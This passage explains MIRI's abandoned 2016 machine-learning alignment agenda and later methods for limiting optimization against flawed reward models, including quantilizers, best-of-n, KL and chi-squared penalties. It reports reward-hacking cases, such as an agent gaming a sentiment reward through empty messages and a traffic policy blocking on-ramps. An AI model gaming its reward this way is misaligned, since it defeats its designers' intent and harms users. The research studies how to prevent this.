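The plans MIRI had wanted to publish appeared first under Nate Soares's name, though other staff wrote parts of them. MIRI was now looking for entirely new foundations for optimization, an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments. It wanted these foundations to make a system's reasoning transparent from the start. MIRI did not expect them to match existing methods in speed or efficiency, and Soares said they would not be used to sort cat pictures any time soon. The researchers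 tested their intuitions about how such systems would behave by writing code, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

MIRI had also decided to keep most new results private unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Soares admitted that this would make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. The policy also means that a lack of published results on mild optimization after early 2017 doesn't prove that nobody at MIRI was working on it. Soares's list of questions that new staff might help answer included whether anyone could reliably limit how much optimization happens inside a system. This is close to the measurement problem that Taylor and colleagues had left open in 2016.

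### Were the problems too hard?

MIRI and Taylor agreed that the problems had proved difficult. Taylor explained that she and her colleagues had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. Typically they knew of a flawed method and had a vague reason to think a better one existed. For example, a reward signal is a poor way to give a system goals about the outside world, but people somehow have such goals, so perhaps a machine could too.

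Taylor contrasted this with MIRI's older research. Before anyone discovered logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, researchers could have a strong intuition that some such method would work given unlimited time. This gave them a definite target. In the machine learning agenda, it was often unclear what would count as a solution. Taylor wasn't sure that the problem of environmental goals could be stated mathematically. She preferred theory to experiment and thought that the agenda's problems were poorly suited to purely theoretical work.

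Mild optimization fits this description fairly well. Taylor could prove a theorem about the quantilizer, but the main remaining difficulty was how to choose the base distribution, which is partly a question about how people behave and so is much less suited to proof.

Taylor also thought the agenda was hard because it was unusually direct. Its aim was to work out how to align an entire AI system, including its goals, assuming powerful machine learning was already available. Under MIRI's older agenda, researchers could make progress on a narrower question, such as how to reason about mathematics, without addressing the whole problem. Taylor had come to believe that some essential questions needed new philosophical ideas before mathematicians could do much with them.

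But MIRI also spent less effort on the problems than it had planned. It had announced in 2016 that half its team would work on the agenda. Taylor wrote that she was officially the agenda's leader but had mostly done other things. Around September 2016, she worked on logical induction. In November and December, she tried to understand why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about AI safety, then spent several months on strategy and on how groups form beliefs. She thought most of this work was a better use of her time, though it had made the official story somewhat misleading.

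The low scores would be fairly strong evidence that the problems were intractable if they had followed a year of full-time work, but Taylor, who led the programme, was usually working on something else. This makes the evidence weaker, although she suspected that she kept finding other work more attractive partly because the agenda's problems were so hard.

An outside reviewer who assessed AI safety organizations for donors at the end of 2017 reached a similar conclusion. The reviewer had considered MIRI's turn towards machine learning a mistake, but found that MIRI had changed direction less than expected. Most of its published work was still of the older, more abstract kind. The reviewer gave credit mainly for finished papers, so could have missed private research and ideas that MIRI had posted only on forums. Even so, the finding matches what Taylor wrote about her own time at MIRI. MIRI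 may have had a much smaller programme to cut back in 2017 than it had planned in 2016.

### Did the departures end it?

The agenda had so few researchers that it was unlikely to continue after its leader left. In October 2016, Soares had described the new programme as a natural result of hiring people with their own perspectives, not as a change in MIRI's strategy. If so, it isn't surprising that the programme faded when those people left.

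The order of events suggests that the departures were not the original cause. Soares recorded his low forecasts in March, and MIRI described Taylor's new research in April, before announcing in July that she and LaVictoire had left. MIRI does not seem to have planned for their departure. In April it estimated that it would spend $2.25 million in 2017, but it spent just under $2.1 million, and it reported that the largest deviation from its projected spending came from the departure of the agenda's researchers.

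MIRI had the means to replace them. It received a $1.01 million donation in May 2017 and raised more than $5.8 million over the year, over two and a half times its 2016 total. It also hired several researchers and engineers. MIRI could probably have rebuilt the programme if it had wanted to, but money alone may not have been enough. Its new researchers had their own interests, and a problem with no clear standard for success is hard to assign to someone who did not choose it.

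### Doubts about machine learning, and shorter timelines

The 2018 plans suggest another reason. The machine learning agenda was about aligning advanced systems that resemble existing ones. Soares wrote that even if researchers made existing systems much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". Someone who believes this has little reason to study how such a system could optimize mildly, because its designers could not tell what it was optimizing.

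MIRI did not give this as its reason for reducing work on the agenda, so the connection is an inference. The timing also counts against it as a full explanation. While fundraising in autumn 2016, Soares was already saying that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new methods that had a better theoretical basis than machine learning. MIRI held this view while it was starting the agenda, and still planned to spend half its research time on the agenda. By 2018, however, MIRI had specific alternatives that it found exciting. Benya Fallenstein had begun the predecessor of one of them about three years earlier.

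Shorter timelines make the decision look stranger. If AGI is near, it will probably be built with something like the methods already in use, because there is little time to develop others. MIRI made this point in April 2017, in the post where it forecast limited progress on the agenda. Concern about short timelines had also helped to start the agenda. According to Taylor, some of her colleagues came to expect AGI sooner around the time in 2016 when she decided that safety researchers should think more about machine learning. During that autumn's fundraiser, a MIRI staff member described the agenda as preparation for a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which AGI arrives soon and uses methods no more principled than deep learning.

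One way to reconcile these facts is to separate how much an answer would matter from how likely anyone is to find it. As an invented example, suppose MIRI raised its probability that AGI would resemble existing systems from 30 to 45 percent, making useful results from the agenda one and a half times as valuable. If MIRI also lowered its estimate of the chance of such results from 20 to 5 percent, the expected value of the work would still fall by more than half. This fits MIRI's statement that the problems were highly important but less tractable.

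Soares wrote that people at MIRI disagreed considerably about AI timelines, and that he would not be comfortable with a course of action that was safe only if timelines were short. He was defending the decision to keep research private, but the same reasoning would support a mixture of projects, including some that need decades to produce results. Some of MIRI's unpublished work in 2017 may also have addressed machine learning more directly than its published work did, since MIRI was hiring engineers for that purpose.

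In August 2016, Soares hoped the agenda would also encourage machine-learning researchers to work on alignment, but MIRI gradually stopped pursuing this aim. By April 2017, it had cut back its outreach to the wider AI community, partly because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had appeared, and was concentrating on closer relationships with a few leading research groups. In 2018, Soares wrote that outreach already made up most of the world's activity on AGI safety and that MIRI would do better to work directly on the core problems. Taylor had also become less willing to choose research for its appeal to outsiders, fearing that this would reward work that looked good to people who were poor judges of it. She still recommended the 2016 paper to newcomers as a useful list of problems and an introduction to a valuable way of thinking about them.

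Difficulty is the best-supported of these explanations, because both MIRI and the programme's leader cited it at or near the time. Most of the people who might have continued the work then left, and MIRI had new research to spend its money and staff time on. Its doubts about existing machine learning probably made it less inclined to try again, but MIRI has not publicly linked those doubts directly to the agenda.

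### MIRI's later course

By its own later account, MIRI concentrated on the new, engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020 and then spent several years reconsidering its direction. It did not return to the 2016 agenda as a major programme. In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) reported that MIRI would continue to support some technical research, but that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time.

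*MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* (2024) describes the new teams MIRI was setting up to carry out this strategy. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI representative cited the organization's recent book and the publicity around it as evidence that MIRI could succeed at work outside its usual expertise.

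## Later methods: best-of-n sampling, divergence penalties and aspiration-based agents

A language model trained on human text assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, so it can serve as the base distribution γ in Taylor's design. To get better replies, developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, and its score serves as the proxy utility U. They can then raise the score by choosing among several replies at each use, or by training the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Either way, they start from a fairly trusted distribution and optimize a flawed score. The methods differ in how much they can raise the probability of any one reply.

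### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from the model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a particular reply only if that reply turns up among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the reply's probability under γ. If B is the resulting distribution, then

B(a) ≤ n · γ(a)

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, so best-of-n also guarantees that its expected hidden cost is at most n times that of γ. The cap holds for any score used to rank the replies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, subtracts a penalty for uncertain replies from the reward before picking the best of n. This may improve the choice, but it doesn't change the limit on expected hidden cost.

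Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can both make a reply at most 10 times likelier than it is under γ, but they spread the increase differently. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes each reply by its percentile u, its rank under γ on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a reply at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 10, the best reply becomes 10 times likelier, one at the 90th percentile about 4 times likelier, and the median reply about 50 times less likely. A 0.1-quantilizer makes every reply above the 90th percentile 10 times likelier. On average, best-of-10 returns a reply at the 91st percentile and the quantilizer one at the 95th. Best-of-n needs 19 draws to match the quantilizer's average, and its limit on hidden costs is then 19 times γ's cost instead of 10. The quantilizer's lower limit for the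 same average follows from Taylor's optimality theorem.

A developer could come closer to the quantilizer by drawing 100 replies and picking one of the best ten at random. A reply appears 100·γ(a) times on average among the draws, and each appearance has at most a one in ten chance of being picked, so the reply's probability of being chosen is again at most 10·γ(a). This method requires ten times as many draws.

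The best-of-n guarantee covers one reply at a time. Over a long conversation, the factors of n multiply, as the corresponding factors do in repeated quantilizing.

### How quality falls while the score rises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of increasing optimization. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the gold model, then optimized replies for the proxies' scores.

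They measured the distance from the original model by KL divergence:

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / γ(a))

where π is the new distribution over replies. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its data. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. A quantilizer with q = 1/60,000 or best-of-60,000 sampling would offer almost no protection.

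Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce similar changes in the score, so Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. KL therefore only partly solves the measurement problem in the 2016 agenda. Their paper cites Taylor's quantilizer among general proposals for reducing overoptimization but doesn't test it.

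*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

With M = 100,000 comparisons, log M is about 11.5. Once the divergence budget is well past that point, increasing it brings no further gain. The paper used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

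Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. Suppose a reply's true quality equals its percentile up to the 95th, and is zero above that because the reward model badly overrates those replies. The average quality is then:

| Method | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| One draw from γ | 0.45 |
| Best of 4 | 0.62 |
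| Best of 14 | 0.43 |
| Best of 50 | 0.07 |
| 0.3-quantilizer | 0.69 |

Best-of-n sampling works best here at n = 4, and drawing 14 replies gives a worse result than drawing one. The quantilizer does best overall, with a lower cap than best-of-4, because it spreads its choice over the good replies ranked just below the bad ones.

Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the turning point. It requires the true quality of a sample of replies. They also tuned "soft" best-of-n, which draws n replies and picks one at random, favouring higher-scoring ones. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 percent of 60,000 replies, the tuned version earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. Their discussion of related work doesn't mention quantilizers. They start from the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest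 bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize.

Developers can also correct the score during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, report that reinforcement learning for language models has moved towards verifiable rewards, which can be optimized for much longer than preference models. They still used a preference model for counselling and creative writing, and its score rose throughout training while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. In their method, a language model periodically reads the replies and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. This allowed longer training and better results. In the agenda's terms, the method is closer to value specification than to mild optimization, because it improves U without limiting optimization.

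### What a KL penalty permits

In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and train the new one to maximize

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖γ)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the exact solution:

π(a) = γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer uses U only to rank actions, but here the probability ratio grows exponentially with the score itself.

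In the school-roof example, the settings below give about the same average proxy utility. The last column also includes a fraudulent scheme that would raise $400,000 and has a probability of one in a million under γ.

| Method | Sponsor | Auction | Raffle | Bake sale | Average U without fraud | Chance of fraud once it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2-quantilizer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 22.5 | 0.000005 |
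| Best of 7 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 22.7 | 0.000007 |
| KL penalty, β = 12 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 22.5 | almost 1 |

Without the fraud option, the KL penalty looks like the most cautious method, since an agent using it still holds a bake sale more than a quarter of the time. With fraud included, the weighting factor of exp(400/12), about 300 trillion, far outweighs fraud's initial probability of one in a million.

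A strict limit on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either, because rare disasters use very little of it. Take an action with probability 10⁻⁶ under γ and a hidden cost of 10⁶, so that γ's expected cost is 1. Now move probability 0.01 onto that action and scale everything else down to make room. The divergence is approximately

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻⁶) + 0.99 · log(0.99) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

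and the expected cost rises from 1 to about 10,000. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 0.92, and its expected cost can't exceed 1.09. If the agent took the harmful action every time, the divergence would be 13.8 nats, which a developer would probably notice. KL divergence averages over what the new policy does, so it hardly registers harm that the policy does only occasionally.

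Part of the trouble comes from using raw scores. If developers replaced U with each reply's percentile, optimizing under the same penalty with β = 0.1 could make no reply more than about 10 times likelier. Khalaf and colleagues approximate this case with a method they call Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of replies and returns the best. Its distribution comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalized optimum with the same average percentile. The method can multiply a reply's probability by at most the average number of draws.

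Some theorists have also shown that best-of-n and KL-constrained training become equivalent as replies grow longer, in the sense that the divergence per token between them shrinks to zero. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether this extends to text in which each token depends on the one before. The two methods may still disagree about rare replies, because a total divergence of 0.08 nats over a thousand tokens is only 0.00008 nats per token.

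A KL penalty works worst when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence from γ is arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above t under γ is t⁻³. A policy that exceeds a million one time in 10,000 can raise the average score by at least 100 with a divergence of about 0.003 nats. One that exceeds a billion one time in ten million can do the same with about 0.000005 nats. If these high scores are entirely due to error, the policy's true utility is no better than γ's.

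Heavy-tailed error can still remove the benefit of quantilizing. Kwa and colleagues also studied a rule that samples from γ but keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. This is a quantilizer whose q is the probability of passing the threshold, though they present it as a possible model of a satisficer and don't cite Taylor. If the error is independent of the true utility and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true utility falls back to γ's as the threshold rises, so an extremely selective quantilizer does only about as well as γ.

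With light-tailed, independent errors, both methods can in theory reach any level of true utility. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these one percent of the time would add only about 0.02 to its average reward, a very small gain for a divergence of 13.35 nats. But overoptimization still occurred in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice a reward model's errors depend on the true quality of the reply, in which case light tails aren't enough to prevent overoptimization.

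In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. Divergence stopped rising sooner with the penalty, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues thought this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

In their experiment with Mixtral, Cohen and colleagues gave an agent a fixed budget of KL divergence. The agent played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral served as γ and also wrote the student's lines. With 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens, the agent used much of its budget early to start an exchange of empty messages with the student. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once the silence had begun, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. GPT-3.5 judged the original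 model's transcripts better than this agent's 89 percent of the time. In longer chats with the same total budget, the silence was even more frequent, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

A cap on probability ratios would not have reliably prevented this. If an agent does something in every episode with a divergence of 20 nats from γ, then γ must give that behaviour a probability of at least e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. A quantilizer with a q that small could also do it in every episode.

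### Penalties that grow with the probability ratio

The chi-squared divergence, written χ², is the average probability ratio under the new policy, minus 1:

χ²(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) · π(a)/γ(a) − 1

In the example with the cost of 10⁶, moving probability 0.01 onto the harmful action produces a χ² divergence of about 100, compared with 0.08 nats of KL. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, subtract β/2 times this quantity from the expected score. The best policy is then

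π(a) = γ(a) · max(0, (U(a) − b) / β)

where the threshold b makes the probabilities add up to 1. "Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization" had derived the same rule for designers who know the average squared error of U under γ, which is also the error that Huang and colleagues assume. If scores lie between 0 and R, no reply becomes more than R/β + 1 times likelier. With R = 10 and β = 1 that is 11 times, whereas a KL penalty with the same settings permits a factor of up to 22,026. For the school roof, β = 5.4 gives an average U of 22.4 and a chance of fraud of about 0.00007. This is over ten times the quantilizer's risk, but nothing like the near-certainty under the KL penalty.

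Huang and colleagues carry out the rule by sampling:

1. Draw N replies from the model and use their scores to estimate b.
2. Go through the replies one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(0, U(a) − b).
3. Return the first reply accepted, or an extra draw from γ if none is.

In best-of-N, considering more candidates also means optimizing harder. In the new method, β alone sets how hard it optimizes, and extra draws only make the approximation more accurate. If the reward model's root-mean-square error under γ is ε, the errors can lower best-of-N's true reward by about √N · ε, which grows with N. Even at the best N, its shortfall from a good comparison policy can be proportional to ε^(2/3). The new method's shortfall is proportional to ε, which Huang and colleagues prove is the best possible rate. With an ε of 0.001, and ignoring constants, the shortfalls are 0.01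 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the new method.

They tested the method on mathematics and chemistry questions. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the percentage changes in accuracy relative to the unaided model were:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
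| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The method helps most when the reward model is poor. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the researchers reported the best β for each case, which they could pick only because they had the right answers. They don't cite quantilizers and instead draw on offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of data and has to be pessimistic about actions that rarely appear in the data.

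Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply χ² divergence to tasks with many steps. They list quantilizers and mild optimization as other ways to avoid reward hacking. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. A maximizer instead raises average speed by blocking the on-ramps with the cars it controls, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

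Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy that stays within the situations the base policy visits,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The divergence is based on the ratio between how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the average of this ratio, while Kosoy penalizes its highest value to obtain quantilal policies.

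Comparing visits deals with small departures that compound. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so that its individual choices look almost normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The method estimates the divergence with a second network, which learns to tell the two policies' visits apart. These are median true rewards over five random seeds, with higher values better:

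| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

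Unlike Carey's quantilizers, the χ² agents beat their base policy on every task. The comparison somewhat overstates the performance of all the penalties, because each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. For the language model, a whole reply counts as one action, so penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition of a proxy.

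A χ² limit still gives weaker protection than a quantilizer's cap when designers know only γ's average hidden cost. The next table sets each kind of limit just loose enough to allow a 0.1-quantilizer and shows the most probability an agent could then put on the action with a cost of 10⁶. Total variation, in the last row, measures the total probability moved between actions.

| What the designers limit | Limit | Most probability on the harmful action | Expected hidden cost |
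|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability ratio | 10 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| χ² divergence | 9 | 0.003 | 3,000 |
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 0.2 | 200,000 |
| Total variation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 900,000 |

Cohen and colleagues reject total variation for a similar reason. They prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected proxy utility gain probability, even when γ is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

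### Gillen's soft optimization

In 2023 the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen proposed a version of soft optimization that builds on the quantilizer and uses the proxy's error to set how hard the agent optimizes. The agent can optimize hard if the proxy is accurate, but should stay close to the base distribution γ if it is poor. Taylor's guarantee already works this way to some extent, since the best q depends on γ's hidden cost, but someone has to supply a figure for that cost.

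The inequality that Laidlaw and colleagues proved later offers one way to do the calculation. A q-quantilizer has a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1. For a single choice whose scores follow a bell curve under γ, the values of q with the best guarantee are about these:

| Correlation between proxy and true reward | Best q | Guaranteed gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.035 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
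| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 1 | 0 |

Even for a proxy with a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee supports discarding only about the worst 70 percent of γ. At a correlation of 0.6, designers who rely on the guarantee should simply copy γ. These are worst-case figures, so a more selective quantilizer might well do better in practice.

This approach is attractive because designers can measure ordinary errors by sampling outputs from γ, having people judge them, and comparing the judgements with the proxy's scores, much as HedgeTune does. But samples miss very rare errors, as they miss rare disasters, and a single such error can be large enough to change the true correlation completely.

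### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked since 2023 on agents that have no score to maximize. Designers choose one or more quantities and an aspiration set, the range of acceptable values for the quantities' expected totals. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent uses a model of its environment to calculate a policy whose expected totals fall inside the set, without combining the quantities into a single number.

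For example, a delivery robot might have the aspiration of delivering 10 parcels a day on average. Each morning one road is open or closed with equal probability, and the robot delivers 6 parcels if the road is open and 2 if it is closed. The robot could aim for 4 parcels in the afternoon after a good morning and 8 after a bad one, for exactly 10 every day. It could also aim for 6 every afternoon, for a total of 12 or 8. Both policies meet the aspiration. Usually many policies do, so the designers can add performance and safety criteria to choose among them. A preference for predictable totals, for instance, would select the first policy.

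The 2024 paper compares this design with quantilizers and with decision transformers, which try to make the expected return equal a target value. It argues that relying on a single real-valued function, as both do, is too restrictive for many tasks. For example, the robot's designers might also want its energy use to stay between two limits, and they shouldn't have to decide how many parcels a unit of energy is worth.

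Aspiration-based agents have a similar purpose to quantilizers but use different mathematics. They have no base distribution and no cap on probability ratios, so Taylor's bound on hidden costs doesn't apply. They are closer to Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, which could meet its target by tossing a coin to choose between a useless plan and a dangerous one. A preference for predictable totals would rule out the coin toss, but it would still allow a robot to deliver exactly 10 parcels every day by driving through red lights, unless the designers had thought to track red lights. A quantilizer based on careful human drivers would rarely run red lights, even if nobody had mentioned them.

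In exchange, designers of an aspiration-based agent don't have to find a distribution that is both safe and likely enough to solve the task. The robot can follow a schedule that no human driver would come up with, if its model of the environment predicts the totals well enough. Designers who do have a trusted distribution could use closeness to it as one criterion for choosing among the policies that meet the aspiration.
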